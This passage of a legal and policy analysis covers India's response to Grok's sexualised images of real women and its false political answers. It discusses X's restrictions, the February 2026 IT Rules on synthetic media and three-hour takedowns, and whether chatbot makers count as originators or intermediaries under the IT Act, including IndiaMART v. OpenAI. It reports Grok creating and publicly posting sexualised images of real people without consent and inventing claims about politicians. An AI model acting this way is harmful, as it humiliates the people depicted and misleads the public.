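The figures are also hard to interpret. The sources didn't specify whether the 3,500 items were all images, whether Grok had made them, or whether "blocked" meant deleted everywhere or hidden only in India. The items equal about 0.2% of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated worldwide. India's share of that total is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the problem in India X dealt with. It does suggest that removing posts one at a time could not have kept pace with Grok, which was producing nearly half a million images of all kinds a day.

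### Limits on the image tool

The changes to Grok itself had more effect. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. According to Storyboard18, Indian officials didn't consider this enough unless X formally declared it as its policy in India. A declaration would have made the limit harder to withdraw quietly, but anyone willing to pay could still have used the tool.

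On 14 January X went further and announced that nobody could any longer prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. About a week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget also reported that the app was still undressing real people. The restrictions therefore did much more to curb the posting of such pictures in public replies, which had made the episode so conspicuous, than to stop people from making images in the app and sharing them elsewhere.

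This did not meet the ministry's central demand that Grok should not generate such content "in any form". Even so, India appears to have taken no further formal step against X over the images. There is no sign of a prosecution or of a court ruling that X had lost safe harbour, and the ministry doesn't seem to have published the action taken report or any review of Grok.

Other governments went further in January. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, but all three had restored access by the beginning of February. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation, and the European Union ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X and searched its Paris offices in February.

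Sinha described India's tone as measured compared with its past conduct, which in one case included sending police to deliver notices. He linked the change to the Trump administration's hostility to regulation of AI and online content. Supreme Court Observer suggests instead that the government negotiated with X to keep its options open, because a court ruling would have set a precedent for every generative AI tool. Both explanations are plausible, but neither rests on inside evidence. The notice itself threatened X's officers with prosecution, so the government's restraint showed mainly in what it did after X's inadequate reply.

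The ministry has continued to combine private talks with the threat to safe harbour. In August 2026 it did so with Meta over child sexual abuse material, and officials said the talks had focused on practical improvements rather than confrontation (Singh, 2026, *India tells Meta*).

### The February 2026 rules

On 10 February the ministry notified amendments to the IT Rules, which took effect on 20 February. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) confirms that the ministry had published a draft for consultation in October 2025, before the Grok notice, so the amendments were not a response to it. Sinha's article of 14 January wrongly dates the notification to November 2025, when the amendments were still a draft.

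The amendments apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that someone has created or altered by computer so that they appear real. Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026) notes exemptions for routine editing and for changes that improve accessibility. Grok's bikini pictures of real women would generally be covered, but its written answers about Modi and Gandhi would not, because the definition excludes text.

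Platforms must take reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful synthetic content. This includes sexually explicit material and content that invades another person's bodily privacy, according to LatestLY (2026). Platforms must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, and must check the answer. Bar and Bench (2026) reported that they must warn users at least once every three months that breaking the platform's rules can lead to suspension.

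Lawful synthetic content must carry a label and permanent metadata, which is information embedded in the file that can help trace its origin. The draft required the label to cover at least 10% of an image. The final rules dropped that minimum and require only that platforms label such content "prominently", as quoted in LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026). This change makes labels easier to adapt to different formats, but leaves more room for argument about whether a small label is enough.

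For the women in the January images, the important parts of the amendment are the duty to prevent such content and the shorter deadlines for removing it. Labels would have done little for them, because anyone reading the thread could already see that Grok had made the picture, and the humiliation did not depend on viewers thinking it was real. A label or metadata might help once someone has copied the image elsewhere.

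Those deadlines caused the most controversy. A platform that receives a takedown order from a court or the government now has three hours to comply, down from 36. The limit is two hours for content showing nudity or sexual acts, including sexual deepfakes, according to *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026). LexisNexis notes that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not just AI-generated posts.

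According to Bordoloi, technology companies, lawyers and digital rights activists objected that three hours was impossibly short and threatened constitutional freedoms. The government defended the changes as essential to protect citizens in the age of generative AI. Its argument is strongest for intimate images, which can spread widely in the 24 hours platforms previously had to act on a complaint. Platforms can also usually recognise such images quickly, although they may not know whether the person shown consented.

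It is much harder to judge within three hours whether a political post is unlawful. According to DW, the authorities can order the removal of content they consider illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. A company that doubts such an order now has little time to get legal advice, let alone go to court, which adds to the pressure to remove disputed posts. The government could have avoided much of this problem by shortening the deadline only for intimate images.

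## Who is legally responsible for what a chatbot generates in India?

Safe harbour protects a company from liability for content that other people post on its service. Grok generates its own text and images, but it does so on X, where most of the content comes from users. The IT Act dates from 2000 and has no category for chatbots, and no Indian court seems to have decided who is responsible for anything Grok has posted.

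The Act defines two roles, intermediary and originator. An intermediary handles a particular electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it, on behalf of another person. An originator is a person who "sends, generates, stores or transmits" an electronic message or causes this to happen, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). That definition excludes intermediaries, so nobody can be both for the same message. Only a person can hold either role, and in law persons include companies but not software. Grok itself can therefore be neither, and the question is which person or company is the originator or intermediary for its posts.

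An originator cannot claim safe harbour, so a court can apply the ordinary law on obscenity, privacy or defamation. Being an originator is not itself an offence, so the court would still have to find that the person did what that law forbids, with whatever intention or knowledge it requires. Several people can be liable for the same picture.

### One post under the IT Act

Suppose a man replies to a woman's photograph on X and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. xAI's system generates the picture, Grok's account posts it and X displays it in the thread. The man is the originator of his request, and X is an intermediary for it. If he later saves the picture and posts it from his own account, he is the originator of that post too, and X can claim safe harbour for it as long as X carries out its duties. The dispute is about the post from Grok's account. Because the Act defines an intermediary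 in relation to a particular record, X could be an intermediary for the man's request but not for Grok's reply.

One can easily argue that the man is responsible for that reply, because he picked the woman, decided what to do to her and knew the result would appear in public. He also fits the definition of an originator, which includes anyone who causes a message to be generated. Mohapatra takes this view of chatbots in general in *Generative AI*, a legal commentary from July 2026. She reasons that an AI system can't generate anything of its own accord, so the user is the originator, the AI is a resource and the service providing it is an intermediary. X took nearly the same position in January, when it promised that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it. In July 2026 xAI sued a man in the United States, accusing him of using Grok to make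 child sexual abuse material, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

But a painter who works only on request still makes the portrait. The definition covers both the person who generates a message and the person who causes it, so the man's responsibility doesn't have to exclude xAI's. Mohapatra's argument is also much weaker for Grok's political answers. The user who asked whether Modi or Gandhi was more honest didn't choose the answer, and the user who joked about a raid didn't ask Grok to credit Gandhi with a Harvard degree. It seems fair to hold users responsible to the extent that their prompts specify the result. By that standard, the man in the example has little defence, but the criminal action that officials reportedly threatened in March 2025 over provocative questions would be hard to justify.

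The case for holding xAI, the developer, responsible rests on its control over what Grok generates. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that Grok is not a neutral tool, because its training data, design and safeguards all shape its output. The January restrictions support this argument, since they sharply reduced the number of images that Grok's account posted, although nothing suggests that users had lost interest in making them. Section 11 of the IT Act also supports it, by attributing records to an originator if they were sent by a system that the originator programmed to operate automatically. However, that section was designed for electronic commerce and assumes that the originator is already known.

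xAI's answer is that it doesn't choose what people ask for. It has made this argument in Britain, where Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is suing over sexualised pictures and a video that users made of her with Grok. The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* describes the case as a question of authorship, between the person at the keyboard and the company that built the machine. Asato holds xAI responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

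In a written defence dated 29 October, xAI denied liability and argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also argued that reasonable viewers would recognise the pictures still online as AI-generated and implausible, and that Asato therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It had removed others, including the video, for breaking its terms. Asato replied that xAI admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details, taking images from the internet and publishing the results from an account it controls, yet calls itself "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility". If her account of the admissions is right, xAI's argument about prompts is much weaker, because the company would have determined part of what its model received.

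The suit concerns English privacy and data protection law, and an Indian court would not have to follow the result. But xAI's second argument could matter in India, because the February 2026 rules cover only synthetic content that appears real. A company could argue that the rules don't cover an obviously fictitious picture. That argument would not defeat an obscenity charge, which doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the picture is real.

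X can argue that it is only an intermediary for xAI, storing and displaying the posts from Grok's account as it does any other user's. The Mondaq commentary accepts this reasoning where a platform merely hosts an AI tool that another company develops and operates. In that case, the developer is directly liable as the originator, and the platform has to act only once it receives a court order or government notice about unlawful content. A platform that builds its own AI into its service may instead become a publisher or originator itself.

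Grok doesn't fit neatly into either situation. In mid-March 2025, X and xAI were separate companies with the same owner, so X could have called xAI a third party with some justification. SpaceX now owns both. Common ownership doesn't by itself make two companies a single legal entity, but it makes it harder for X to present Grok as a third party's product.

Besides giving Grok an account, X let anyone call up the bot beneath a stranger's photograph, so pictures that might have stayed in a private chat appeared as public replies. To keep safe harbour, X would generally have to show that it had not started the transmission or selected its contents, which is difficult when a feature of its own service produced the post. The official who thought in March 2025 that X seemed responsible may have had a similar argument in mind, but gave no legal reasoning.

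India already has a simpler rule for finance. According to the commentary, the securities regulator, SEBI, amended its regulations in 2025 to make every firm it supervises solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, whether the firm built or bought them. Under a similar rule for social networks, X would be responsible for Grok regardless of who owned xAI at the time. But a small business that rents a chatbot would also be responsible for faults it can neither inspect nor fix.

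### *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*

The closest Indian ruling concerns ChatGPT. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT withheld links to its site and sent users to sellers' own websites or to competing marketplaces. OpenAI explained that IndiaMART was on the US Trade Representative's 2024 list of "notorious markets", which names sites associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that the list had no legal force and that ChatGPT still showed other marketplaces on it, such as DHgate and Taobao.

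The court at first saw a strong prima facie case (one that looks strong before a full hearing) of selective discrimination against IndiaMART, according to OECD's *IndiaMART Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Discriminatory Exclusion from ChatGPT Results* (2025). But on 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show IndiaMART's links while the case continued. He held that no contract, statute or constitutional provision gave IndiaMART a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers. He also noted that IndiaMART had blocked ChatGPT from collecting material from its website.

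IndiaMART had argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and therefore owed it duties under rule 3(1)(n) of the IT Rules. The rule requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, and IndiaMART read it as forbidding discrimination. Justice Kapur rejected the argument. He reasoned that a search engine works like a directory, showing which websites may contain the information, whereas a language model uses what it has learned to generate new content that answers the question directly. He called ChatGPT "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary" and said that, on first impression, it was an originator.

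This reasoning applies at least as well to Grok, which composes its replies in the same way and also publishes them on X. Publication could matter a great deal, since IndiaMART's disparagement claim failed partly because OpenAI had published nothing about the company. However, neither JSA's account of the order nor SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* mentions Grok, and the judge did not have to consider a social network that displays a chatbot's posts.

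The ruling is also provisional. According to SCC Online, the judge stated plainly in the interim order that OpenAI is not an intermediary, but also called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it to be decided at trial, after technical and expert evidence. High courts in other states don't have to follow the ruling.

Another reason for caution is that the company in this case benefited from not being an intermediary, because it escaped a duty. In a case about defamation or a fake nude, the company would want to be an intermediary so that it could claim safe harbour. It would then have every reason to present evidence, which the Calcutta court has not yet heard, that its chatbot merely processes what users and websites supply.

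The ruling also creates a difficulty for the ministry. The due diligence duties in the IT Rules apply to intermediaries, and Justice Kapur held that OpenAI had no obligation under rule 3(1)(n) because it is not one. By the same logic, a chatbot company that counts as an originator would escape the duty to prevent unlawful synthetic content that the ministry added in February 2026. It would also have no safe harbour, so the ministry's usual threat to remove that protection would have no effect on the company best able to change the model. X would still have duties over what it displays. The February rules, however, seem to be based on the assumption that some services that generate content are intermediaries, since otherwise it would make no sense to require intermediaries to stop users from creating or generating unlawful material.

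Justice Kapur observed that the Act predates modern AI. He said that government advisories were not enough and that Parliament should pass a law dividing liability between developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation over the system". This would suit the example of the bikini picture, where both the man and xAI contributed, but lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat X. The law would also be hard to apply, because a victim would have to show who controlled what inside a system she can't examine. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) lists opaque decision-making and the involvement of several companies among the features of AI that strain India's liability law.

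### The government's answer to Parliament

Manish Tewari, the Congress MP who in 2025 had doubted that the government would dare to send X a notice, asked the ministry whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, were intermediaries. He also asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own.

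Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said in a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 29 July 2026 that the IT Act was technology-neutral. He said that whether a service was an intermediary and could have safe harbour depended on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to the ANI report *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

A good argument for such a test is that a chatbot can do several things, and a single label would fit some of them badly. If Grok only lists links to users' posts, it works much like a search engine, which the Act counts as an intermediary. But xAI looks like an originator if Grok calls a politician corrupt or makes a picture. The test could also cover new products without an amendment to the Act each time.

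But Prasada did not answer Tewari's question about which functions lead to which result. Many of Grok's replies combine other people's content with its own, since it draws on posts on X and then writes a verdict in its own words. A company can't tell from Prasada's answer how much rewriting turns other people's content into its own, or whether it should follow the rules for intermediaries in the meantime. On separate guidelines, Prasada said only that any measures "considered necessary" would go through the usual legislative procedures. Neither ANI nor Outlook India mentions Grok in its report of the exchange. Officials had been more definite about Grok in January, when they called it a "content creator" and said that safe harbour covered X but not the bot.

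Prasada also repeated that intermediaries that break the IT Rules lose their protection and face action under other laws. Past enforcement gives companies little reason to fear this. ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found in March 2026 that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, even when it complied late. The threat may still work, since by then platforms had acted on more than 141,000 web addresses that the government had sent them through Sahyog. This means that companies usually settle these matters by removing content, so courts get few chances to decide who created it.

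Courts can also order removals without deciding that question. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that on 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a government minister. A removal order may be enough for a victim who mainly wants a picture taken down, but it doesn't help someone who wants compensation or wants the developer to change the system.

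### From existing law to a new one

Nadkarni writes that in December 2025 the government still preferred to rely as far as possible on existing laws, including the IT Act, the data protection law and intellectual property law. A different parliamentary committee, which oversees the IT ministry, was studying AI at the time. Its members included Priyanka Chaturvedi, whose letter about Grok preceded the January notice. Ministry officials gave evidence to the committee on 5 January, the day X's action taken report was first due.

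The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked the ministry how it would deal with false AI outputs that people with little digital experience might accept as true. This concern is similar to the complaint about Grok's answers, though neither the question nor the reply names Grok. The ministry's reply, printed in the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), cited its March 2024 advisory, platforms' duties under the IT Rules, digital literacy schemes and criminal penalties for spreading false news. It did not explain who would be liable if a chatbot composed the falsehood itself.

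Section 66D of the IT Act punishes cheating by impersonation, but the ministry also told the committee that it punishes offensive messages, including fake news. That description better fits section 66A, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 ruling that X relied on in Karnataka. Existing law therefore offers less protection against a chatbot's false statements than the ministry's description suggested.

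The committee presented its report on 30 March 2026 and recommended a comprehensive AI law, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) and Vision IAS's *Standing Committee Report on Impact of the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, drawn from several ministries. Its tasks include finding gaps in regulation and considering whether the law needs amendment.

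The ministry has also proposed a second amendment to the IT Rules, which would make its advisories binding. This would respond to the Internet Freedom Foundation's objection that the ministry had no power to issue general directions such as those it sent X in January. Opponents can still argue that the ministry can't give itself this power by writing a rule, because rules have to stay within the Act that Parliament passed. They can also point out that if the March 2024 advisory had been binding, companies would have had to obey a permission requirement that the ministry soon abandoned. The amendment would not settle liability for chatbots, because, like the other duties in the Rules, it would apply to xAI only if xAI counted as an intermediary.

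By the summer the ministry wanted more than amended rules. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told PTI that the present law predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said existing law had so far been adequate for deepfakes but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). He would not give a date for it. The article names X as a platform that must remove deepfakes but does not mention Grok. On 9 July Krishnan said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Prasada was more cautious in his reply to Tewari less than three weeks later, when he spoke of new measures only "if considered necessary".

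On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus mainly on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He didn't list liability for a chatbot's answers as a separate subject. He said "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for such risks, which suggests he wouldn't leave everything to users. But "the industry" includes both the company that builds a chatbot and the platform that displays its posts, so he left open whether xAI or X would be responsible.

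On 24 October the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that Vaishnaw expected consultations to begin in the coming weeks. By 6 December the consultation paper was four weeks late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
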